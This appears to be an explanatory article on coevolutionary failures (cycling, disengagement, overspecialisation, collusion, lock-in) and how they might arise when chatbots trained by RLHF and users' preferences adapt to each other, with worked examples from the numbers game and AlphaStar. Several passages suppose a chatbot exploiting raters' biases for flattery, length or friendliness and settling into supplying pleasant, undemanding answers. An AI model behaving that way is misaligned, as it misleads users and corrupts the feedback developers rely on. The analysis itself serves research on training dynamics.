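# Pathologies of coevolution when AI models and human preferences adapt to each other

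## How models learn from human preferences, and what coevolution means

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. People's preferences change too. Someone who reads a chatbot's prose every day may come to like it or tire of it, and their later choices can feed the next round of training. Biologists speak of coevolution when species shape each other's evolution, and computer scientists have borrowed the word for programs that learn against each other.

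Computer scientists have deliberately set up coevolution since the early 1990s, mostly in the hope that two competing populations of programs would drive each other to improve. Often, the populations instead cycled through the same strategies, stopped learning, or settled into a state where both scored well enough without performing the task well. The field calls these failures pathologies. Researchers don't yet know whether these pathologies also affect AI models that learn from people whose preferences are changing.

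### Training on preferences

Models usually learn from human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps, following the procedure OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. First, developers take a language model that can continue a text and train it on questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Second, they collect human comparisons of answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Third, they use the reward model's scores to train the first model, now called the policy.

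The comparisons come from paid raters or from ordinary users. A rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Many chat products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Developers rely on such judgements because, as Lambert explains, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the chosen answer is only better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

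To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73 per cent of the time. A difference of 3 raises this to 95 per cent, and a difference of 0 gives 50 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the penalty for each comparison as the logarithm of 1 + e^(−d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. In the example, the penalty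 is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a less expected choice changes the scores more.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 7 does not by itself show how good an answer is. A single score per answer also cannot represent circular preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores will fit. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to treat preference learning as a game.

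Raters also disagree with each other, and the reward model has to combine their judgments. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and freely adjustable scores, the fitted rewards rank answers in exactly the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random rival. The rivals come from whatever pool of answers the developers collected, so the same answer might win 80 per cent of its comparisons in a weak pool and 40 per cent in a strong one.

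The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the idealised solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 5. When β is high, small errors in the reward model can therefore cause large shifts in what the chatbot writes.

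After this training the model writes different answers, and the old comparisons are a poor guide to them. Developers therefore collect new comparisons on the current model's outputs and train it again. Meta's Llama 2, for example, went through 14 stages of data collection. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this repeated process online RLHF, and calls training on one fixed set of comparisons offline RLHF. Online RLHF can pick up changes in what people want, which a fixed set cannot, so it allows the model and people to adapt to each other.

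Preference training is now only one part of how developers finish training a model. Lambert describes it alongside a newer method that uses tasks whose answers can be checked for correctness, such as mathematics problems. These checks don't depend on tastes that could shift. Developers still use preferences to train tone, format, and other qualities that people recognise but cannot easily define.

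### Coevolution and scores that depend on the opponent

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one on a fixed test, copies the best with small random changes and repeats. This score is called objective because it does not depend on the other candidates. In a coevolutionary algorithm, the score is subjective because it depends on how each candidate fares against others that are evolving at the same time. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter, describes these algorithms as a way to attack problems for which nobody has a function that evaluates solutions. Preference training also starts without such a function.

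The example that popularized the method dates from 1990. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, recounts how the computer scientist Daniel Hillis tried to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of 16 items in order. When he tested the networks on random lists, the best one needed 64 comparisons. Most networks soon sorted most of the lists, so the test no longer distinguished between them. Hillis then let the lists evolve as well and rewarded those that the networks failed to sort. The best network now needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best design known at the time.

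Cartlidge explains the appeal with tennis, where players can be judged by counting their victories, without defining what makes a good player. But if a player wins half her matches one year and 70 per cent the next, she may have improved, or her opponents may have got worse or taken up a style that suits her. If she and all her opponents improve at the same rate, she keeps winning half her matches and her record shows no progress. Scores from different generations of a coevolving population are ambiguous in the same way, because each generation faces different opponents. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that even the ranking of two candidates can reverse as the opponents change.

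*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes a learner's local progress, against current opponents, from historical progress, against earlier ones, and global progress, against all possible ones. Early experiments with competing robots produced real gains at first. After that the gains were only local, as the robots improved against their current rivals but got worse against strategies that the rivals later took up again. A common remedy is an archive, a store of past opponents that new learners must still do well against.

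The remedies do work in some settings. In a simulated chase between predator and prey robots, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compared three archive-based algorithms with a fourth that instead tests learners on opponents they have not trained against. All four made global progress in the long run, though at quite different rates. So coevolution can succeed if scores depend on more than the current opponent.

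### The failures

Cycling happens when learners keep changing and beating their current opponents, but return to strategies they have used before. Cartlidge gives the example of schools in England and Wales, which moved from the basics to a broad curriculum of ten subjects in 1989, then back towards literacy and numeracy after employers complained. One cause of cycling is intransitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Another is forgetting, since a learner that faces only current opponents can lose an old skill just before it becomes useful again. As a chatbot and its users adapt to each other, its answers might shift from warm to blunt and back, with the developers recording an improvement each time.

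In disengagement, one side gets so far ahead that all its members, or all its opponents, score the same. Selection then has no differences in score to act on, and skills can decay because losing them doesn't lower a member's score. The same problem arises in an exam when too many pupils get the top mark. In August 2003, 38.9 per cent of mathematics candidates at A-level, the English school-leaving exam, received an A, and universities found it harder to pick out the best. A chatbot would disengage from its raters once they could no longer see which of two answers was better. If their votes split evenly on every pair, the Bradley–Terry formula assigns every answer the same score, so training on those scores doesn't move the policy towards any answer.

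Overspecialised learners do well against their current opponent or judge but poorly in general. Examples are pupils who drill for one exam and Cartlidge's imaginary tennis players, who face slow opponents and learn to hit the ball ever harder at the expense of accuracy and stamina. This is a known risk for chatbots too, and Lambert lists biases in human comparisons that can pass into the trained model, including preferences for flattery, length and certain formatting.

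Collusion happens when two learners that score each other gradually start giving easy scores. It doesn't require intent. A lecturer and students can fall into exchanging generous marks for kind course reviews without ever discussing it. The result is often a mediocre stable state, in which nothing pushes either side to improve although both could be much better. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who take turns playing White. If all the players deliberately lose whenever they play Black, each population wins half its games, the same as if everyone had played their best. A chatbot and its users would be in this state if the users had come to approve of pleasant, undemanding answers and the model had learned to supply them.

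Lock-in is a state in which a model and its users converge on a narrow set of outputs or beliefs and reinforce them in each other. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) derive lock-in from a mathematical model of preference drift, which is change in people's preferences over time. They find that enough reference data from outside the feedback loop prevents lock-in.

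According to Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, cycling is more likely when the task is intransitive, overspecialisation when it has several objectives, and disengagement when one side has the easier job. Chatbots have several objectives, since an answer should be true, clear, kind and short. They may also have the easier job, because a model can write in seconds a long technical answer that a rater would need an hour to check. Finding out whether human preferences between chatbots are intransitive requires data.

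### Three loops at three speeds

"Coevolution" of models and human preferences can refer to at least three processes. The fastest is the retraining loop, in which developers update the reward model on the policy's new outputs and then train the policy on the updated reward model. Lambert describes a typical small contract for preference data as supplying weekly batches over six weeks, with the hope that the model visibly improves by the fourth or fifth. Even if human preferences stay the same, the reward model changes in this loop because it has to score different answers.

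In the user loop, individual people adapt. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with a slanted AI assistant shifted people's opinions on the topic. How fast people adapt surely varies with the person and the habit, though months seem a fair guess. The change affects the model only when developers train on what those people choose next.

The culture loop is slower still. In this loop, the general sense of what good writing sounds like, or what a normal opinion is, shifts for everybody, including people who never use a chatbot. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that AI assistance alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write and makes their work more alike. Later models then learn from text that earlier models helped produce, a process that probably takes years.

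Under Cartlidge's strict test for coevolution, each evolving individual must get its score from something that evolves in response. The retraining loop nearly meets this test, because the policy gets its scores from the reward model, and developers fit the reward model to comparisons of the policy's latest answers. The user loop meets only half of it, because users score the model but nobody scores the users. In the culture loop, it is hard to identify the evolving individuals, unless they are phrases and ideas, which do spread or die out.

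### Whether models and users are opponents

The main doubt about this comparison is that most research on the pathologies concerns contests, and a person who asks a chatbot for help is not in one. Users do not win when the model loses, and nobody selects their preferences for beating the model, as Hillis selected lists for defeating sorting networks. Any selection among users probably runs the other way, because people who dislike a chatbot stop using it and stop voting, which leaves the ones who are easier to please. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) separates competitive coevolution from cooperative coevolution, in which both sides benefit. Ordinary chatbot use looks more like the cooperative kind.

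Two terms from game theory help state the doubt more precisely. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. When the whole audience stands at a concert, anyone who sits down alone can't see, though everyone would be more comfortable if they all sat.

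Preference training contains a zero-sum game between answers, in which two answers compete for one vote. Halpern and colleagues describe a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on pairwise preferences instead of using a single score. The goal is a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of comparisons. Theoretical results about cycles in zero-sum games apply fairly directly to this competition between answers, but applying them to the relation between the model and its users requires a further argument.

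The gap is narrower than it looks, because competitive coevolution is rarely pure conflict either. Each side needs the other to score at all. Cartlidge compares this to the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected in Australia after 1950. It later became milder, since a virus that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread. A system has mixed motives when the two sides share some interests but not others, and models and their users are closer to this than to opponents in chess.

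Mixed motives matter more for some failures than for others. Disengagement requires only that scores no longer distinguish between candidates, and overspecialisation only that the judge has habits a learner can exploit. Collusion depends on a shared interest, because neither side in a strictly zero-sum game gains by going easy on the other. A user who enjoys agreement and a model whose score rises with agreement share such an interest, so mixed motives make collusion more likely. They cast the most doubt on cycling, which requires one side to gain by moving away from the other, whereas Wei and colleagues assume that preferences drift towards whatever the model shows. Cycling could still occur if users grow bored enough to move away from what they are shown.

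## Cycling and disengagement in the numbers game

In most coevolution experiments, researchers can't easily tell whether the learners are improving, because every score depends on the opponents. Hillis could tell because, as Cartlidge describes, he tested the best sorting network of each generation on every possible list, but nobody can test a chess player or a chatbot so completely. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack therefore studied coevolution in the numbers game, an artificial setting they introduced in 2001 in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. The game is so simple that anyone can see how good each player is, yet coevolution can still fail in it.

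In the simplest version, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. The number is the player's objective score, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected on it directly would easily get close to 100. The coevolutionary algorithm selects only on the subjective score, which depends on how many contests a player wins against members of the other population. Noble summarises the results in a university lecture, *Co-evolutionary Design II*. With two populations of 25 players and 15 opponents for each player, both populations climbed to the maximum. With only one opponent for each player, the populations periodically disengaged.

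### Disengagement step by step

Cartlidge repeated the experiment with two populations that he calls hosts and parasites. Each player is a string of 100 binary digits, and its number is the count of ones. Each player meets five opponents per generation. The program then fills the next generation by repeatedly picking five players at random and copying the one with the best score, with occasional mutations.

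Suppose the hosts range from 60 to 66 and the parasites from 64 to 70. A host with 66 can beat some parasites that a host with 60 can't, so it tends to leave more copies, and the hosts improve. If the parasites pull ahead and range from 70 to 76, every host loses every contest, so all the hosts tie at zero and all the parasites tie at a perfect score. The program then chooses parents at random, so a host with 60 leaves as many copies, on average, as a host with 66.

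Mutation then drags quality down. In most of Cartlidge's runs, it replaces 3 per cent of the digits with random ones in each generation. In a player with 80 ones and 20 zeros, that means replacing 2.4 ones and 0.6 zeros on average. Half of the new digits match the old ones, so the player loses 1.2 ones and gains 0.3, a net loss of 0.9. For a player whose number is *n*, the general formula is:

$$\text{expected change per generation} = 0.03 \times (50 - n)$$

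Without selection, the population therefore drifts towards 50, halving its distance from that value about every 23 generations. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) conclude in *Caring versus Sharing* that populations close to the optimum are likely to degenerate once they disengage. If both populations drift towards the same value, they will eventually overlap again and the race can restart. This is probably why disengagement came and went in Watson and Pollack's experiment.

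Extra opponents help because they make each player more likely to meet one near its own level, and only games against such an opponent can show which of two similar players is slightly better. Cartlidge found that larger samples and populations made disengagement rarer but never ruled it out. Once the weakest parasite is stronger than the strongest host, adding opponents doesn't help.

Cartlidge gave the parasites an advantage by making 75 per cent of their new digits ones, while the hosts stayed at 50 per cent. Without selection, the parasites drifted towards 75 and the hosts towards 50, so they were unlikely to re-engage. In a typical run, they were disengaged from generation 150 to 175 and again from 250 to 500. When he raised the parasites' figure to 90 per cent, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never re-engaged.

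He also let hosts evolve against random opponents that did not evolve. These hosts hovered around 60, because a few of the random opponents fell within their range. Hosts in a coevolving system did about 30 points better while the two sides stayed engaged, but fell to about 50 when they disengaged. A long disengagement can therefore make coevolution worse than evolving against random opponents.

Preference training has no mutation, but its penalty for moving away from the starting model could have a similar effect. When raters can't tell which answers are better and all the scores are equal, the idealised solution is the starting model, so further training would undo earlier gains.

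### Wins that go round in a circle

Watson and Pollack also gave players more than one number, which makes intransitivity possible. In one version, the rule is to compare two players on the dimension where they differ least. Three players with two numbers each are enough to form a circle:

| Contest | Difference in first number | Difference in second number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,6) against (4,5) | 3 | 1 | (1,6), because 6 is more than 5 |
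| (4,5) against (2,4) | 2 | 1 | (4,5), because 5 is more than 4 |
| (2,4) against (1,6) | 1 | 2 | (2,4), because 2 is more than 1 |

A population that moves from (2,4) to (4,5), then to (1,6) and back to (2,4) wins at every step and ends where it began. A winning step can also make a player worse overall. For example, (6,2) beats (5,5) because the first numbers differ by only 1, but the total falls from 10 to 8.

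With ten numbers instead of two, a player can win by being slightly better on one number even if it is much worse on the other nine. Noble reports that selection in this version drove objective quality down. The algorithm could still distinguish winners from losers, so the decline came from selecting winners that were objectively worse, rather than from the random drift that disengagement causes.

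A mathematical analysis of the two-number game is more encouraging. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals consider a single player that takes small random steps, keeping each one only if the new version beats the old. They prove that, over time, the player moves in the average direction of its winning steps. Under the rule above, half of the winning steps raise both numbers, while the other half raise one number and lower the other by more. The average winning step still raises both, so by this theorem the player improves about 41 per cent as fast as it would if the rule compared totals.

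If the two numbers have a maximum, the player approaches the best possible pair but never settles there. Near the maximum, most steps that raise both numbers would exceed it, so a growing share of the winning steps lower one of them.

Some other games are worse. If the winning steps cancel out exactly, the player wanders at random, and neither a larger population nor a requirement to beat the last several generations helps. Funes and Pujals show that almost no game has the perfect balance this requires. They also describe a deceptive game in which the average winning step leads to a position that loses to the starting point, so the longer the player evolves, the more certain it is to lose to its early versions.

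A model that learns from people's votes can therefore still improve even if their preferences are circular. Its progress depends more on whether the changes that win votes are also improvements on average.

### Good at one thing

Watson and Pollack reversed the rule to produce overspecialisation, comparing players on the dimension where they differ most. With two numbers, (9,4) beats (6,6) because the first numbers differ by 3 and the second by 2. The winner is lopsided but has the higher total, as the winner always does when there are two numbers.

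The protection disappears with more dimensions. Noble describes a run with ten, where the best possible player scores 10 on each. A player with 9 on one dimension and 3 on the other nine has a total of 36, but it beats a player with 5 on all ten, whose total is 50, because the largest difference between them is the 4 points on the first dimension. In the experiment, the populations specialised in a few dimensions at a time and never produced a good all-rounder. While those few dimensions decide the contests, selection doesn't preserve scores on the others, and mutation erodes them.

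A rater who compares two chatbot answers in a hurry may apply something close to this rule. If one answer is far longer or friendlier, the rater may choose it even if the other is a little better in several less obvious ways.

### Measuring progress without an objective score

In the numbers game, researchers can plot the objective score and see each failure as it happens. Win rates alone can be misleading. During Cartlidge's long disengagements, the parasites won every contest while their quality fell.

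Cartlidge describes a partial solution that Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed in 1995. They play the best individual of each generation against the best of every earlier generation and plot the results on a grid, with darker squares for greater success. Steady progress appears as a smooth gradient from light to dark, cycling as diagonal bands, and stagnation as a uniform shade. Cartlidge found that the patterns can be ambiguous and recommends combining them with other methods. Developers could run a similar check by asking raters to compare a new chatbot with all its predecessors, although the raters would judge every version by their current tastes.

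Even a learner that beats all its ancestors has shown only historical progress. In *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), Thomas Miconi argues that much of the confusion about coevolution comes from treating local, historical and global progress as the same thing. According to Miconi and Channon's *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, natural selection produces only local progress, and an archive can add historical progress, but people who use coevolution to solve problems want global progress, which neither local nor historical progress guarantees.

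### Remedies and their costs

The best-known archive is the hall of fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew developed in the 1990s. The algorithm stores the best individual of every generation and tests new learners against a sample of these champions as well as current opponents. A learner that has forgotten an old skill will then lose to the old champions that exploit this weakness. League training for game-playing programs builds on the same idea.

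One drawback of the hall of fame is the computing time it takes. Another is that it keeps growing while the current population stays the same size. If an algorithm drew opponents at random from 25 current rivals and a hall with one champion per generation, the rivals would make up 20 per cent of the pool after 100 generations and about 2 per cent after 1,000. As Cartlidge points out, the process gradually turns back into ordinary evolution against a fixed test, and learners can again get stuck on solutions that no small change improves.

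Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano found evidence of this drawback in robot experiments that Miconi and Channon recount. Robots that evolved with a hall of fame made more historical progress, meaning they were better at beating their own ancestors. But in the more complex settings they made less global progress, losing more often than they won against robots that had evolved without a hall of fame.

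An archive is also limited when the judges are human, because developers can store an old model and run it again but can't bring back last year's users with last year's tastes. They can keep those users' recorded choices, but these cover only the answers the users saw.

Pareto archives deal with intransitivity by treating each opponent as a separate test instead of adding up the wins. One player dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Dominance can't form a cycle, because if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C. The algorithm discards only dominated players. In rock-paper-scissors it keeps all three moves, because each beats a move that the other two don't.

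de Jong, in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, presents an archive that never gets worse and can accept any improvement it is able to detect. Earlier methods guaranteed progress only in limited cases, or had such strict conditions for accepting a newcomer that they could stall. On two intransitive test games, archives of this type improved steadily and did far better than the same method without an archive.

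They can help in transitive games too, because cycling doesn't require a circle of wins. Suppose good play takes two skills, but the current opponents test only one. Learners may lose the other skill, and new opponents may exploit the loss. Selection may then restore that skill while the first one decays.

Pareto methods require a lot of computation when few players dominate others. Cartlidge notes that the set of undominated players can grow very large and hardly change, and that the method doesn't show which of them to use as the final answer. Funes and Pujals warn that in intransitive games undominated players may be everywhere. Still, Noble reports that Pareto selection outperformed standard coevolution when he and Watson evolved strategies for Texas Hold'em poker, a complicated game.

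Neither kind of archive is aimed at disengagement. For that, Cartlidge and Seth Bullock proposed reduced virulence, taking the idea from parasites such as the myxoma virus. Let *x* be the number of contests a parasite wins, divided by the number that the most successful parasite wins. The parasite's fitness, which determines its chance of leaving copies, is:

$$f(x,\lambda) = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

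Fitness is highest when *x* equals λ, which is set between 0.5 and 1. When λ is 0.75, the ideal parasite wins three-quarters as often as the most successful one, and winning more often than that lowers its fitness. This is because a parasite that beats every host gives them all the same result, and selection can find the better hosts only if some of them win.

In Cartlidge's typical runs of the numbers game, setting λ to 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged throughout, even with the 90 per cent advantage for parasites. Switching to 0.75 after the populations had fully separated had no effect, because all the parasites then share the top score. This makes *x* equal to 1 for each of them, so the formula gives them equal fitness.

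The cost is weaker pressure to improve. Cartlidge measured it by letting a single population play against itself, so that it could not disengage, and recording the average number after 600 generations:

| λ | Fitness when *x* = 0.5 | Fitness when *x* = 0.75 | Fitness when *x* = 1 | Average number reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 99.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 94.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 75.1 |

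The best λ is therefore the highest one that keeps the two sides engaged. It depends on how uneven the contest is, so someone has to find it by trial or adjust it during the run.

Reduced virulence also prevented cycling in another of Cartlidge's games. Each parasite tosses a coin whose bias depends on its genes. The toss determines whether a host must match enough of the parasite's "heads" genes or its "tails" genes to win. With ordinary scoring, the hosts alternated between specialising in heads and specialising in tails. With λ at 0.5, they settled on a strategy that could handle both. When Cartlidge instead rewarded hosts for beating parasites that few others could beat, the hosts split into two groups of specialists and stayed that way, an example of a mediocre stable state.

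Miconi and Channon remove disengagement differently, by comparing two members of the same population on their margins against a shared opponent. A host with 60 loses to a parasite with 75 by 15 points, while a host with 66 loses by only 9, so the second host wins the comparison. This works whenever contests produce a continuous score. A rater who only picks the better of two answers provides no margin, and asking for a margin would help only if the rater could see the difference between the answers.

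Other work changes which opponents a learner faces. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, a 2019 paper on predator and prey robots, reports the first long-term global progress in experiments of this kind. Its algorithm periodically splits the opponents into a training set and a validation set, and rejects changes that make a robot better against the training set but worse against the validation set. Progress was faster when the robots faced clearly different opponents and when the algorithm kept robots that did well against the hardest opponents.

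Benford and Lehre, in *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, support the same approach with a mathematical analysis of combinatorial games (games of pure strategy such as Nim). They note that theory still gives limited guidance on how to avoid the pathologies. If variety matters as much for human judges, a chatbot would learn less from its raters as their tastes became more alike.

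## Self-play leagues in StarCraft II

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, against a large archive of past opponents. AlphaStar learned partly through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. Self-play had already produced very strong chess and Go programs. But many strategies in StarCraft II have counter-strategies, so a program that plays only its latest copy can keep winning without getting better.

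### Training against the latest copy

The main strength of self-play is that it avoids disengagement, because a copy of the program is always an even match. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a small rise in a player's score increases its chance of winning, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 in an even match but about 0.01 for a player that already wins 99 per cent of the time, so the training signal is about 25 times weaker. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) consider self-play well suited to games with a single scale of skill, but point out that it assumes any version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones.

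Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the program starts out too fond of rock:

| Version | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | Paper |
| 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | Scissors |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% | Rock |

Against version 1, paper scores an average of 0.4 points per game, rock 0 and scissors −0.4. Training therefore makes paper more common, producing version 2, which beats version 1 by 0.16 points per game. Version 3 beats version 2 by the same margin. The best reply to version 3 is rock, so training brings back version 1, which beats version 3 by 0.16 points per game.

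Fictitious self-play, a method from the 1950s, trains a program against all of its past versions equally. Together, the three versions above play each move a third of the time. Every reply to that mixture scores 0 on average, so training doesn't push the program to favor another move.

### The league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. They choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, and see only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe how they trained AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Each agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for winning and penalized it for moving too far from the play it had learned by imitation. During training, the researchers regularly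 saved frozen copies of the agents and added them to a league as permanent opponents. After 44 days the league had almost 900 of these players.

Twelve agents kept learning, and they had different jobs:

| Learner | Number | Opponents | Return to the human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and frozen players of every kind | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with their earlier versions as easier practice | After every saved copy |
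| League exploiter | 6 | Frozen players of every kind | After a quarter of saved copies |

The main agents were meant to play well in general. A main exploiter only had to find a weakness in the current main agents, even if any other opponent could beat it. League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could counter. The league thus made use of overspecialisation, because the main agents then had to learn to beat the exploiters.

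Vinyals and colleagues found that fictitious self-play wasted many games on opponents the agent almost always beat. They therefore chose frozen opponents with a probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the agent's chance of winning and *p* sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. If an agent beats three opponents 95, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, it would meet them in about 4, 37 and 59 per cent of its games with *p* at 1. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, they used *x*(1 − *x*) instead, which favours even matches and would change those shares to about 10, 55 and 35 per cent.

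Main agents played 35 per cent of their games in ordinary self-play and 50 per cent against opponents drawn from all frozen players using this weighting. The remaining 15 per cent were against past main exploiters and old main agents that the current ones could no longer beat. The finished agents played anonymously on the game's official online service and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

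### Removing parts of the league

To find out which parts mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments with one map and one race. They first compared ways of choosing opponents, without any exploiters:

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
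| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, which means the higher-rated agent should win only about 52 per cent of games. But the last column, which averages over the course of training, shows that plain self-play forgot much more. At a typical point in training, some earlier version could beat the current one in more than half of games. Training only against past versions prevented this but produced much weaker agents. A developer who tracked only the average rating would have seen almost no difference between plain self-play and the mixture.

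Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. On this scale, an agent rated 284 points above its opponent wins about three games in four.

Human data had the largest effect. Without it, AlphaStar's rating was 149, far below the 603 of the strongest built-in program tested. Starting from a model that imitated human players raised the rating to 1,020, and also penalising departures from that model's behaviour raised it to 1,400. Adding rewards for following strategies from human games brought it to 1,540. AlphaStar therefore owed much of its strength to human data that stayed fixed as the league changed.

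In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, but this explains only part of the gap. New main agents consistently beat old ones, but the matches against people did not test whether someone could learn to exploit an agent by playing it repeatedly.

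### Separating skill from circles

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to split any table of wins into a transitive part, which a single rating per player explains, and a cyclic part, which is left over. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be player *i*'s win rate against player *j* minus one half, so that an even match counts as 0. A player's rating is the average of its row in the table, including the 0 for playing itself:

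$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} a_{ij}, \qquad a_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

The remainder, *c*ᵢⱼ, is the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example with three Go programs. Two were variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a network that evaluates positions ("Value") and the other a network that proposes moves ("Policy"). The third was Zen.

| Contest | Win rate of the first | Minus one half | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
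|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value against Policy | 70% | +0.20 | −0.07 | +0.27 |
| Policy against Zen | 100% | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.27 |
| Zen against Value | 60% | +0.10 | −0.17 | +0.27 |

The ratings are 0.03 for Value, 0.10 for Policy and −0.13 for Zen, and they predict the wrong winner in two of the three contests. The cyclic part is a game of rock-paper-scissors, equally strong in each contest, and accounts for 71 per cent of the sum of the table's squared entries. Balduzzi and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds instead of the win rate, and added two numbers per player to describe the cycle. Their method predicted all three winners correctly.

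A game can have a large cyclic part even when no players beat one another in a circle. Suppose Ann beats Bob and Carl 55 per cent of the time, and Bob beats Carl 99 per cent of the time. Ann is the best player, but her rating is only 0.03, while Bob's is 0.15 because of his easy wins over Carl. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that the Elo ratings used in chess fail on games like this one. They propose a different split that ranks the players correctly. Showing that real circles exist therefore requires checking the results between individual players as well as the size of the cyclic part.

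### Training against an equilibrium

When there is no single best player, a program can train against a mixture of opponents, as in policy-space response oracles (PSRO). *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes PSRO as a method in which each side keeps a pool of policies and records how they do against each other. Each side then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against a mixture of the opponent's pool, and adds it to its own. The mixture is often a Nash equilibrium of the current pool.

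In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the best reply is paper, which is added to the pool. The equilibrium is now all paper, so scissors is added next. With all three moves in the pool, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time. No reply can beat that mixture, so the search stops, whereas plain self-play would have gone back to rock.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared three versions of PSRO with self-play in Colonel Blotto, where each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The best version trained each program against those it already beat or tied. Training each program against those it lost to would make the pool less varied, because rock would become more like scissors to beat paper. Self-play did worst when only its final program counted. When the researchers kept all the programs it had produced, it slightly outperformed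 two of the three versions of PSRO, so much of the benefit in this game may come simply from keeping old programs.

### The spinning top

The number of old versions needed depends on the game. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that in games people enjoy, circles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) are rare among the weakest strategies, most common at middling skill and rare again near the top.

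The proof that the middle is wide uses deliberately silly strategies. In Go, each player could place the first stones on their own half of the board as a code for which strategy they are following, then win or resign according to a table agreed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Tic-tac-toe has less room for codes, so the same argument guarantees a cycle of only 47. Strong players can't use moves this way because they need them to play well.

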